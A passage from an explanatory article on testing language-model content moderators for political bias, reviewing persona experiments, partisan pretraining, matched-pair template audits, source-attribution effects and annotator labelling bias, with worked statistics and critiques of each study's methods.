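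## Experiments that change the moderator's role or training

Researchers can test a moderator for political bias by changing its role or training and comparing which posts it flags. Some tell a finished model to judge posts as someone with particular political views would. Others train a model on partisan text and then adapt it to detect hate speech or misinformation. Because the posts stay the same, systematic differences in the decisions come from the role or the training.

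### Two hundred thousand personas

Civelli and colleagues released a large experiment of the first kind in October 2025. The journal *Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology* has since published it, according to *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026), a statement from the researchers' own university, the University of Queensland.

The personas came from PersonaHub, a public collection of 200,000 short, computer-generated descriptions of people. Six models with freely downloadable weights took the Political Compass Test as each persona, so each model's answers gave every persona a political position. Three models read only text: Llama 3.1 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. The other three also read images.

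The researchers then picked 400 extreme personas per model by each of two methods. The first took 100 from each quarter of the compass, ranked by this score:

score = 0.6 × extremity + 0.4 × (1 − distance from the diagonal)

Extremity is the distance from the centre of the compass, and the diagonal runs from the centre to the corner. Both quantities are fractions of the largest value in that quarter. A persona therefore scores well if it is far from the centre and about equally extreme on the economic and social axes. The second method ignored the social axis and took the 200 personas furthest to the economic left and the 200 furthest to the right.

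Some of the chosen descriptions are plainly political, such as a socialist who argues that free trade perpetuates exploitation. Others are not, such as a libertarian-left example describing a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball. A persona's label reflects how the model answered the questionnaire in that role, and those answers depend partly on how the questions are worded. The few hundred most extreme personas, selected from 200,000, will have included some whose scores were flukes. That probably makes the measured differences smaller than they would be between personas with unmistakable politics.

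The personas from the four corners all judged the same 458 memes from a Facebook test set and 10,000 texts from Hate-Identity, a collection of hateful and harmless texts that records which group each hateful text attacks. The personas from the economic extremes all judged the same 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups.

### Steady accuracy, shifting strictness

On Hate-Identity, personas barely changed overall accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B went from 0.808 without a persona to an average of 0.813 with one, and Llama-3.1-70B went from 0.780 to 0.783. The one exception was on the memes, where the smallest Qwen vision model dropped from 0.638 to 0.573. That drop is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of all the shifts as negligible.

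The averages conceal larger differences between the corners of the compass. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B on Hate-Identity:

| Persona | Flag rate | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian right | 31.5% | 73.8% | 51.1% | 78.9% |
| Authoritarian left | 34.7% | 79.2% | 49.8% | 78.1% |
| Libertarian right | 35.2% | 80.9% | 50.0% | 78.2% |
| Libertarian left | 36.7% | 83.5% | 49.5% | 77.9% |

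These figures imply that out of 1,000 texts, about 218 were hateful and 782 were not. With an authoritarian-right persona, the model caught 161 of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged 154 of the others. With a libertarian-left persona, it caught 182 and wrongly flagged 185. The second persona caught 21 more hateful texts but also raised 31 more false alarms. These changes nearly cancel out, so accuracy fell by only one point. A platform that tracked only accuracy would hardly notice that the number of flagged texts had risen by a sixth.

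The results are more mixed than Civelli and colleagues' summary, in which left-leaning personas flag more and right-leaning ones flag less. In Llama-3.1-70B, libertarian-right personas flagged slightly more than authoritarian-left ones, so the social axis mattered at least as much as the economic one. In Qwen2.5-32B, personas from three of the four corners flagged between 28% and 29% of the texts, while libertarian-left personas flagged 32.5%.

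The researchers also checked whether personas with similar politics gave similar verdicts. They measured this mainly with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

| Model | Hate-Identity, same ideology | Hate-Identity, different ideologies | Political posts, same side | Political posts, opposite sides |
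|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.654 | 0.562 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.856 | 0.828 | 0.639 | 0.517 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.878 | 0.840 | 0.583 | 0.414 |

Personas agreed more with their allies in all three models. The gap was small on general hate speech and much wider on political posts, and it was widest in the largest model. All the gaps were statistically significant in the researchers' tests, but those tests overstate the significance because the pairs of personas are far from independent. The 400 personas form 79,800 pairs, and each persona appears in 399 of them.

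In Llama-3.1-70B, two personas from the same political side gave the same verdict on 79% of the political posts, while two from opposite sides did so on 70%. Even personas on the same side disagreed on about one post in five, and opposing politics raised the disagreement rate by about nine percentage points.

A smaller study by three members of the same team, *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini, 2025), had found almost no effect. The researchers had one vision model with about 8 billion parameters judge memes as 60 different personas. Agreement (kappa) was 0.863 between personas in the same quarter of the political compass and 0.851 between personas in different quarters. They then wrote the political leaning explicitly into 40 personas. This still made little difference on the memes, but on a harder set of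 tweets with images, agreement was 0.85 to 0.86 within each political side and 0.81 between sides. They concluded that political personas matter little for detecting hate. The later results suggest that this conclusion depended on using a small model and content that was mostly not about politics.

### Attacks on the left, attacks on the right

The experiment's 688 political posts bear most directly on neutrality. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that left-wing personas were more likely to flag the posts, and a ratio below 1 means that right-wing personas were.

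| Group attacked | Odds ratio, Llama-3.1-8B | Odds ratio, Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B, left personas flag | Llama-3.1-70B, right personas flag | Odds ratio, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 2.141 | 1.978 | 69.6% | 51.0% | 2.194 |
| Communists | 2.466 | 1.632 | 68.8% | 55.0% | 1.778 |
| Democrats | 1.709 | 1.240 | 64.9% | 49.0% | 1.925 |
| Left-wingers | 2.116 | 1.736 | 61.2% | 41.4% | 2.233 |
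| Right-wingers | 1.761 | 0.777 | 63.1% | 75.9% | 0.543 |
| Republicans | 1.536 | 0.776 | 55.5% | 68.0% | 0.589 |
| Conservatives | 1.774 | 0.740 | 53.9% | 61.6% | 0.728 |
| All posts | 2.021 | 1.445 | 62.8% | 50.5% | 1.652 |

In the smallest model, left-wing personas flagged more posts whoever the target was. In the two larger models, personas on each side flagged more of the attacks on their own camp than opposing personas did. Civelli and colleagues call this a defensive bias.

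A single odds ratio can't distinguish a strict moderator from a partisan one, but two of them can. Suppose that giving the model a left-wing persona instead of a right-wing one multiplies the odds of any flag by S, for general strictness. Suppose it also multiplies the odds by D when the post attacks the left, and divides them by D when the post attacks the right. Then:

odds ratio for attacks on the left = S × D

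odds ratio for attacks on the right = S / D

Dividing the first by the second removes S and leaves D². Multiplying them removes D and leaves S². Applied to the posts about left-wingers and right-wingers, this gives:

| Model | Ratio of the two odds ratios (D²) | Strictness S | Partisan asymmetry D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.20 | 1.93 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.23 | 1.16 | 1.49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.11 | 1.10 | 2.03 |

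With Llama-3.1-8B, left-wing personas had nearly twice the odds of flagging a post, and it hardly mattered whom the post attacked. Users might find such a moderator too strict, but both sides would have the same complaint. With Llama-3.1-70B, the personas were about equally strict overall, and nearly all of the difference between them depended on which side the post attacked.

The figure of 4.11 is the largest from the three obvious pairings. For the same model, comparing Democrats with Republicans gives about 3.3, and comparing liberals with conservatives gives about 3.0. For Llama-3.1-8B, all three pairings give between 1.1 and 1.2, so the contrast between the two models doesn't depend on which pairing is used.

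The last row of the table of flags shows how easily an audit could miss this asymmetry. Over all the posts, Llama-3.1-70B has an odds ratio of 1.652, which makes left-wing personas look stricter in general. The ratio is that high because most of the posts attacked the left; the published rates imply at least seven in ten. If the posts had attacked each side equally often, much of the overall difference would have vanished, but the asymmetry would have been just as large.

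### Where the experiment is weak

All 688 political posts had the label "hateful", so every flag counted as correct, the flag rate equals recall, and a persona that flagged every post would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore measures how much political hate a moderator misses. It can't show whether a left-wing persona would also remove legitimate criticism such as "Party A's leaders lied about the budget", which is what many people fear most from political bias. On Hate-Identity, greater strictness did produce more false alarms, but those texts concern ethnic, religious and other social groups, so they provide little evidence about how moderators treat criticism of parties.

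The political posts also have no persona-free baseline. Civelli and colleagues ran the models without personas on the other two test sets, but they report no such figure for the political one in the main results or the appendices. Without it, readers can't tell which personas changed the model's usual behaviour. With left-wing personas, Llama-3.1-70B flagged 63.1% of attacks on right-wingers and 61.2% of attacks on left-wingers, which looks even-handed. With right-wing personas, it flagged 75.9% and 41.4%. The two groups were attacked in different posts, and the attacks on left-wingers may be milder, so these figures don't show that only the right-wing personas were biased. The same left-wing personas also led the model to flag attacks on liberals far more often than attacks on conservatives. A baseline would help, but matched pairs of posts that differ only in the group attacked would help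 more.

The result's main limitation is the wording of the instructions. The prompt told the model to "embody the given persona" and to reflect its "likely values, biases, worldview, and sensitivity level to hateful content". The model then had to decide whether *the persona* would consider the text hate speech. The prompt mentioned guidelines but did not include any. A model that followed these instructions perfectly should change its verdicts from persona to persona, since committed partisans probably do take insults to their own side more seriously.

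Testing whether a moderator is robust to politically loaded instructions requires keeping the rules fixed while changing the role. In this experiment, the moderator was told to apply the persona's opinion as the rule, so changing the role also changed the rules. The results show how far a role can steer a moderator that is told to follow it, but not whether the same role would matter if the moderator also had a detailed policy.

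This also affects how to interpret the trend with model size. Civelli and colleagues warn that partisan effects may grow as models become more capable. There is very little evidence for the trend, since all three text models date from 2024 and only two of them belong to the same family. Better models also follow instructions better, so they should produce a wider gap when told to judge as a partisan would, and a narrower one when told to apply a written rule and ignore who is under attack.

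The university's statement that the outputs of moderation models "reflect embedded ideological biases" goes further than the data. The experiment measured biases that the researchers introduced through the prompt, not any that the models had by default.

### Could political framing reach a working moderator?

Experiments that give a moderator an ideology are usually defended on the grounds that politics can enter its instructions in less obvious ways, even if no platform would tell it to think like a Marxist or a free-market purist. The people who write a policy prompt may choose examples that favour one side. Users may get to set their own filters. Volunteers who run a forum may write its rules and a description of what the forum is for.

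A conference talk covered in Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* suggested that language models could be used for personalised moderation, as on the social network Bluesky, and for community moderation like that on Reddit and Discord. A forum's prompt might begin "This is a community for people who are fed up with Party B" and then give an ordinary rule against threats. The first sentence shouldn't affect how the model classifies a threat against Party B's voters, but it might.

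Evidence from a different task, summarisation, suggests that slanted wording can influence a model without any persona. In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026) asked five small models to summarise speeches from the US Congress. Every prompt gave the model the role of "helpful assistant", but some also contained liberal or conservative catchphrases. Another model graded the summaries for political neutrality from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 4.24 to around 2 when the prompts contained catchphrases. However, a summary leaves far more room for slant than a yes-or-no verdict, and those prompts openly asked for a partisan viewpoint.

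The reply remains mostly untested for moderation itself. Civelli and colleagues tested the bluntest form of political instruction, and Debevc and colleagues found smaller average persona effects on hate-speech detection. Neither experiment tested the situation the reply describes, in which a detailed platform policy stays constant and only the political slant of the text around it varies.

Any such effect would also be more serious if the framing came from the platform rather than from a user's own choice. A user who picks a filter that flags attacks on her own party more readily than attacks on others changes only what she sees. If the same framing gets into a platform's central policy prompt unnoticed, it affects what everyone can say.

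### When a model resists its role

Political personas influenced heavily aligned models less than "uncensored" ones in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, a study of hate-speech detection (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, ACL 2026). Developers train heavily aligned models extensively to avoid harmful output, while uncensored models have little such training. The aligned models were also more accurate, classifying 69.0% of the texts correctly by a strict standard, compared with 64.1% for the uncensored ones.

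The preprint, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2025), reported 78.7% accuracy for the aligned models, a lead of 14.6 percentage points. In the final version, the lead is only 4.9 points. The final version is also more careful about the cause, attributing the differences to "censorship-as-deployed" instead of to safety alignment in isolation. Finished models of the two kinds can differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

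A model that resists personas may suit a platform worried about loaded instructions, but it can still be biased. The preprint called safety alignment a "strong ideological anchor", and alignment could fix a model in a biased position as well as a neutral one. If a model flags hate against Party A more readily than equally bad hate against Party B whatever its role, left-wing and right-wing personas will give identical results, and a persona test won't reveal the bias.

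A fixed lean may also be harder to correct. If assigning a model a partisan role doesn't change its decisions, instructing it to apply the same standard to both parties might not change them either. Resistance is therefore desirable only in a model that is already even-handed by default.

*Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) also reports a bias that persisted across roles, though it was a bias toward strictness rather than toward a political party. Three models judged content while playing people from different demographic groups. Their verdicts agreed closely across personas, and they flagged too much content as harmful with or without a persona. A test that measured only agreement between personas would have rated these models as robust and missed the over-flagging.

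### Training on partisan text

Training can give a model a political leaning that shows up without any later instruction. The best-known experiment of this kind, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023), predates the persona studies. The researchers started with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that developers typically turn into a classifier. They continued its training on four bodies of text: left-leaning news, right-leaning news, and posts from left-leaning and right-leaning Reddit forums. To avoid creating hateful models, they first removed text that a classifier marked as hateful.

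Most of the resulting models moved only slightly on the political compass. Training on left-leaning Reddit posts caused the largest shift, moving RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis. The researchers then trained the original model and the four partisan versions on the same labelled examples of hate speech and, separately, of misinformation, so the detectors differed only in their earlier training on partisan text.

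On one of the hate-speech test sets, overall performance was almost identical, between 88.3% and 88.8% for all five versions. (The measure was balanced accuracy, which gives hateful and harmless texts equal weight.) Differences appeared when Feng and colleagues split the results by the group under attack:

| Extra training text | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Christians | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
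| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 87.7 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 87.7 | 83.7 | 86.9 |

Both left-trained versions were better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people. Feng and colleagues say that right-trained versions tended to do better on hate speech against dominant groups such as men and white people, but their results only partly support this. The version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored worst of the four on hate speech against men. Most of the gaps are between one and two points, too small to support firm conclusions about any single group.

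The misinformation detectors showed a more directly partisan pattern. Left-trained versions were stricter with false claims from right-leaning outlets and laxer with those from outlets such as CNN and the *New York Times*, and right-trained versions did the reverse. For example, both right-trained versions accepted as true a false item about Donald Trump's claims of a crime epidemic, while both left-trained versions accepted a false item that quoted Bernie Sanders on water prices in Flint. Training on right-leaning Reddit posts lowered overall performance on this task from 88.8% to 86.0%.

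Feng and colleagues proposed combining detectors with different political leanings. On misinformation, the combination reached a balanced accuracy of 90.9%, compared with 88.6% for the best single partisan detector. Combining classifiers usually raises accuracy anyway, so the gain may not have come from their political variety.

RoBERTa is small and can't follow written instructions, so the experiment is better evidence about fixed classifiers than about today's language models. Later attempts to train an ideology into language models haven't always covered moderation. *SubData* (Bernardelle, Fröhling and colleagues, 2024) describes two 2024 projects that used the Political Compass Test to check whether such training had worked.

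Bernardelle and colleagues tested whether personas would reproduce the pattern that Feng and colleagues had found. They had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters judge 25,000 statements, 2,500 about each of ten social groups, in the roles of 20 left-wing and 20 right-wing personas. They expected left-wing personas to be more protective of minorities and right-wing personas to be more protective of majorities.

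In all three models, left-wing personas flagged more statements about all ten groups. With Mistral-7B, which reacted most strongly, the odds ratio was 1.359 for statements about Black people and 1.393 for statements about white people. The ratio of the two is 0.98, so the personas differed in strictness but hardly at all in whom they protected. Bernardelle and colleagues suspect that models of this size can't take on a persona in any finer detail. That would fit the results for Llama-3.1-8B on political posts, where strictness also explained nearly all of the difference.

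Llama-3.1-8B was tested in both experiments, and its overall odds ratio between left-wing and right-wing personas was 1.068 for statements about social groups and 2.021 for attacks on political groups. The prompts and sets of personas differed between the experiments, which may explain some of the gap. But an auditor who tested a moderator only on standard hate-speech collections, which contain few attacks on parties or their supporters, could easily conclude that political roles make almost no difference.

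## Experiments that change the post or its author

In a matched-pair test, the researcher changes only the party, group or politician that a post mentions, or only the author's name, and checks whether the moderation decision changes too. This allows a direct comparison, which Civelli and colleagues could not make because they used different posts about each side.

To swap the target, the researcher writes a template, such as "[Party]'s councillors couldn't organise a queue at a bus stop," and fills the gap with Party A and then Party B to make a matched pair. The researcher keeps the policy prompt, model version, settings and punctuation the same, and submits each version in a separate request so that the first verdict can't influence the second. Both versions are ordinary political mockery, which most platforms allow, so the system should flag neither.

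### Counting the pairs that split

One pair proves little, so the researcher repeats this with many templates and sorts the pairs by outcome. Suppose that 1,000 pairs give these counts:

| | System flags the attack on B | System leaves the attack on B up |
|---|---|---|
| System flags the attack on A | 300 | 42 |
| System leaves the attack on A up | 18 | 640 |

In 940 pairs, both versions got the same decision. In the other 60, the system flagged only the attack on A 42 times and only the attack on B 18 times. Overall, it flagged 34.2% of attacks on A and 31.8% of attacks on B. The difference of 2.4 percentage points comes entirely from the 60 pairs with different decisions, since (42 − 18) / 1,000 = 2.4%. The odds ratio for matched pairs is 42 / 18 = 2.33. If each of those 60 pairs were equally likely to go either way, a result at least as uneven as 42 to 18 would occur in about three of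 every 1,000 tests.

If the split pairs had divided 30 to 30, the system would have been just as inconsistent but would not have favoured a party. An audit should therefore report how many pairs split and in which direction. Running identical posts repeatedly shows how many splits to expect from noise alone.

A pair of this kind occurred by accident in March 2026. According to OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns* (2026), ChatGPT warned users that links to WinRed, a Republican fundraising platform, might be unsafe, but did not do so for links to ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart. OpenAI blamed a technical glitch. The incident exposed a real fault, but one case of unequal treatment can't show a political bias, especially since the two websites differ in more than the party they raise money for.

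### OpenAI's moderation tool in 2023

Rozado (2023) tested the moderation tool OpenAI was running in January 2023 for *Danger in the Machine*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. Rozado combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 hostile sentences about each group tested, then recorded which ones the tool marked as hateful.

The tool flagged negative comments about liberals more often than the same comments about conservatives. It showed the same kind of gap between Democrats and Republicans, and between women and men, flagging comments about Democrats and women more often. Lists of 26 and 820 adjectives gave similar results, so the gaps did not depend on one list of insults.

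Rozado observes that the tool mostly favoured groups that the left regards as disadvantaged. It also favoured Democrats and liberals, whom few people would call disadvantaged, and this makes the political gap harder to explain as a deliberate policy of protecting the vulnerable. The test had no reference labels, so it can't show whether the tool was too strict about insults to Democrats or too lax about insults to Republicans.

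OpenAI already knew that such sentences caused problems. Its paper on the tool, quoted by UnHerd (2022), describes extra training data built from templates such as "[subject] is selfish/foolish/narrow-minded", with either real demographic groups or random objects as the subject. The group quoted as an example is an ethnic one, so the extra data may never have covered political parties.

OpenAI has since moved to a newer moderation model, and no one seems to have published a direct repeat of Rozado's test on it. The 2023 result shows that a widely available moderator can have a partisan asymmetry, but it is too old to show that current moderators do.

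### One text, seven systems

The largest experiment with swapped targets compares systems with one another. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, built each sentence from up to four parts:

- the word "all" or "some"
- one of 125 groups, which included ordinary names as well as slurs
- one of 55 hostile phrases, such as "are a plague on society" (the published totals work out to 54)
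- in most sentences, one of 70 endings that ranged from vague hostility to a call for violence

Every combination appeared once, which produced 958,500 hostile sentences, or 7,668 about each group. Fasching and Lelkes also added positive and neutral sentences to look for false alarms, bringing the total to more than 1.3 million.

Seven systems scored the sentences: the dedicated moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, four general-purpose models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and Perspective API. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for hostile sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. The systems' scores had a standard deviation above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups.

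The average score and its spread also depended on the kind of group:

| Kind of group attacked | Average hate score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 0.822 | 0.194 |
| Race | 0.786 | 0.231 |
| Gender | 0.769 | 0.223 |
| Religion | 0.737 | 0.246 |
| Class | 0.576 | 0.296 |
| Ideology | 0.557 | 0.280 |
| Education | 0.557 | 0.311 |
| Special interests, such as animal rights activists | 0.500 | 0.311 |

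Groups defined by politics, class or interests thus got lower and less predictable scores than groups that the law commonly protects. The lower scores aren't necessarily mistakes, because Fasching and Lelkes define hate speech as disparaging people for protected characteristics such as race or gender. By that definition, an insult to Democrats isn't hate speech. The spread in scores is more troubling for a platform, because its treatment of political insults depends heavily on which supplier it picks.

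Hostile sentences about "woke people" scored 0.943 with Mistral's service and 0.417 with OpenAI's, partly because Mistral's is stricter in general. Mistral's score for these sentences equaled its average across all groups, and Perspective's was within 0.01 of its own average. OpenAI's score was at least 0.16 below its average, so its service protected this group less than most others.

The two moderation services each seemed to use a fixed threshold for calling a sentence hateful, about 0.40 at OpenAI and 0.63 at Mistral. The general-purpose models' threshold varied from group to group. Fasching and Lelkes point out that even with a fixed threshold, the scores themselves may treat groups unequally.

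Positive sentences mostly scored below 0.02, but they averaged about 0.1 on Mistral's service and Perspective. Mistral's service gave praise of white nationalists a score above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave it 0.02. Mistral's seems to have reacted to the group's name and OpenAI's to the sentiment. Positive statements about Republicans also averaged above 0.1 on Mistral's service, though Fasching and Lelkes give no matching figure for Democrats.

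The 125 groups include Democrats, Republicans, liberals and conservatives, but Fasching and Lelkes never compare the two sides directly. They also gave the general-purpose models no policy to follow. The prompt asked the models to rate a text for hate speech and say whether it needed flagging, but deliberately left hate speech undefined. The experiment therefore shows how differently the systems apply the term by default. It shows much less about how they would enforce a platform's rules, and it doesn't establish which system was right. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* reports that the two researchers have since begun comparing the scores with human judgements.

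### Swapping groups on current models

Newer models still change their verdicts when only the group named in a post changes. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in September 2026. It used 421 templates from HateCheck, a public test suite, and filled each with seven groups in turn: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

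All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95% on the full suite. Yet changing the group changed the verdict in 10.5% of the 325 hateful templates for Hy4, 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax.

With more than two groups, counting split pairs becomes unwieldy, so Wang and Song calculated an excess error for each group:

excess error = the group's error rate − the average error rate of the other six groups on the same templates

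Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than otherwise identical statements about the other groups. For DeepSeek, the gap was 4.4 points. To estimate the uncertainty in these figures, Wang and Song resampled whole templates instead of single sentences, because results for the seven versions of a sentence are not independent.

In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed an attack on women, its stated reason was that the statement expressed personal dislike or didn't target a group, even though it recognised a protected group in at least one other version of the same template. Models' explanations don't always reflect how they reached a verdict, but these suggest a specific misreading that an auditor can test.

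Wang and Song also found that the models seemed to over-flag harmless posts about some groups, but this largely disappeared once every group had the same templates. HateCheck contains reclaimed slurs for only some groups, and those sentences had caused most of the gap. Without matched templates, this difference in the test set would have looked like a fault in the models.

None of the seven groups is a political party, but the method would apply directly to parties. Hy4 treated some hostility towards immigrants as legitimate comment on policy, and the same error would occur with parties. Attacks on parties nearly always have some policy content, so a model would have more opportunity to make this error for one side only.

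In a task related to moderation, models judged otherwise identical sentences differently depending on which politician was named. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from news reports. Seven models judged, in six languages, whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral about the person named. They judged sentences more favourably when the politician was from the left or centre, and less favourably when the politician was from the right or far right. The bias was stronger in larger models. A moderator that reads a sentence as more hostile when it names one politician rather than another might also flag that version more often, though the experiment didn't test this.

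### Changing only the name on the text

Other experiments keep the text the same and change the author it is attributed to. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, used 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two Llama models labelled each statement as positive, neutral or negative about immigration, both without a party name and under each of four party names. The researchers repeated each labelling ten times and used the majority label.

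Attributing a statement to the Greens raised the probability of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points, and attributing it to the centre-left Social Democrats raised that probability by 6.7 points. Attributing it to the far-right Freedom Party lowered the probability by 15.9 points and made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely.

These averages include many statements whose meaning is obvious regardless of who wrote them. For a statement in the middle of the range, the published coefficients imply that the Greens' name raised the probability of a "positive" label from about 14% to 60%. In the original experiment, ten human coders reacted to the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party but not to those of the two centrist parties, and the largest effect was 22 points.

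Chen and colleagues found that models also changed their votes on parliamentary motions when the same motion was attributed to a different party. The negative effects were stronger than the positive ones and followed ideology more closely.

An author's stated nationality can affect a model's judgment as much as their party. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) collected 192,000 ratings by having four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements under ten conditions. The models had written the statements themselves, and average agreement was above 90% when no source was named. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by 6.2 points on average and by 24.4 points on international politics.

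DeepSeek scored one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and at 0% when it was attributed to a person from China. The model's explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to oppose independence. Grok 2's score for a plea for public healthcare similarly fell from 95% to 0% when the plea was attributed to an American. Germani and Spitale conclude that the models penalise a mismatch between the author and the opinion, rather than the author alone.

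In October 2026, Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, reported a preregistered test of that idea on current models. Two sources were each paired with two texts, so that a general preference for one source would produce the same gap on both. With GPT-6 Sol, the gap depended on the text:

| Argument rated by GPT-6 Sol (0 to 1) | Attributed to CODEPINK, a left-wing anti-war group | Attributed to College Republicans |
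|---|---|---|
| National-security argument | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil-rights argument | 0.742 | 0.721 |

If the model simply trusted Republicans more, it would have rated both arguments higher under their name. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also showed sizeable effects of this kind on German or Swiss topics, while GPT-4o stayed below the study's reference value of 0.05 on every pair. The study used six texts and tested none without a named source, so it can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the rating or the Republicans' name raised it.

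Loi denies that paying attention to a source is always bias. An argument against the speaker's own interest may deserve extra credit, and a manifesto line about "modern" immigration policy means something different coming from the Greens than from the Freedom Party. But Loi considers it a mistake to let doubts about the source change the score for the argument itself.

Moderation has similar cases. "Party A's voters are parasites" is probably self-mockery if a known Party A supporter wrote it, and a human moderator would want to know that. A rule against threats gives much less reason to consider the author's party. None of these source experiments involved judging whether a post broke a rule, so their effect sizes don't measure differences in removal rates. The experiments still give a platform reason to withhold the author's name and profile from the model unless the rule requires them.

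### When the two versions are not equivalent

Swapping the group named in a sentence can also change the sentence's meaning or accuracy. One of Fasching and Lelkes' phrases is that a group should "go back to where they came from", which is a familiar demand for expulsion when applied to immigrants but hardly makes sense for Republicans. Likewise, "All [group] are violent" is a slur against most groups but close to a factual description of some of the extremist groups on the list.

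Parties are easier to swap than that, but they have histories too. If someone set fire to Party A's office last month, "Burn their office down" is a more credible threat against A than against B, and a moderator who knows the news could reasonably treat the two differently. Adding templates doesn't solve this, because if one side has suffered more violence, many of the pairs will be unequal in the same direction.

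Templates also don't look much like real posts. Fasching and Lelkes acknowledge that theirs lack coded language, new slang and cultural references. A system might treat "All Democrats are evil" and "All Republicans are evil" identically and still misclassify ironic posts from one side.

A third objection is that the policy itself may call for unequal treatment. Many platforms forbid attacks on religious groups but allow harsh comments about political parties, so a system that treats comments about Muslims and Republicans differently may be following the rules. This objection is weak against Rozado's political result, because very few written policies would protect Democrats but not Republicans.

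### Making better pairs

Human checks can remove many unequal pairs. Before the test, people from both political sides should read both versions alongside the written rule and say whether they deserve the same decision. Elbouanani and colleagues used a decision diagram to exclude sentences that a swap would make false, for example by calling somebody other than Donald Trump "US President". Reviewers in a moderation audit would also have to consider recent events.

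Invented names help separate political bias from general inconsistency. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to analyse imaginary violations of international law, then swapped the aggressor and the victim. Some pairs of countries were in conflict or political tension, some were on ordinary terms and some were fictional. The models treated even the fictional countries somewhat unequally, though they could hardly have learned a bias about them. On a 15-point scale, the additional inequality for countries in conflict or tension ranged from 0.50 to 2.11 points, depending on the model. Rewording one opening sentence without swapping the countries also changed the answers considerably. A moderation audit could include invented parties and harmless rewordings as controls.

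To get closer to real use, researchers can start from real posts and change only the party's name and whatever has to change with it, such as its leader. An edited post may still read slightly oddly, which may affect the model's decision. Half of the original posts should therefore be about Party A and half about Party B, so that this effect applies equally to both. Posts that depend on one party's slogans or scandals can't be edited this way, so the results won't apply to them.

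The model should receive the written policy with every post, and the audit should report permitted and violating pairs separately. If the model flags only one post in a pair, it has wrongly flagged one side's post when both are permitted, or missed an attack on one side when both violate the policy. Chance and Chang likewise compare moderation systems' decisions with the systems' own stated policies. For source effects, Germani and Spitale recommend running the same text with and without the source and giving the model structured criteria, in a notice carried by the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft.

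Putting a definition of hate speech in the prompt doesn't guarantee equal treatment. When Wang and Song repeated their test with HateCheck's definition, the gap for women remained, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. One model also began to miss more of the attacks on immigrants, whom the definition doesn't mention. A platform that adds a list of protected groups to its policy prompt should therefore rerun the matched pairs, including those for groups not on the list.

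## Contested labels and the tasks most exposed to bias

Wang and Song could count errors because HateCheck supplies a correct label for every sentence. Real political posts have no such labels, so an auditor has to ask people whether each post breaks the rules, and any slant in their labels then looks like a slant in the system.

Suppose a system flags 100 attacks on Party A and 100 attacks on Party B, and 80 in each group violate the rules on a careful reading. If the labellers excuse 20 of the violating attacks on B, the measured precision is 80% for attacks on A and 60% for attacks on B. An auditor using these labels would conclude that the system over-protects B, although it treated both parties alike. The same auditor would find no bias in a classifier trained on these people's labels, because it would share their slant.

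Matched pairs require less of labellers, but when the system treats the two items in a pair differently, only a reference label can show whether it wrongly flagged one or missed the other. A test set also can't reveal wrongful flags if every post in it is hateful, as in the political one that Civelli and colleagues used.

### How annotators' politics affect their labels

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts contained swearing, five were in African American English, and five expressed prejudice against Black people. The annotators also answered questions about their politics and beliefs.

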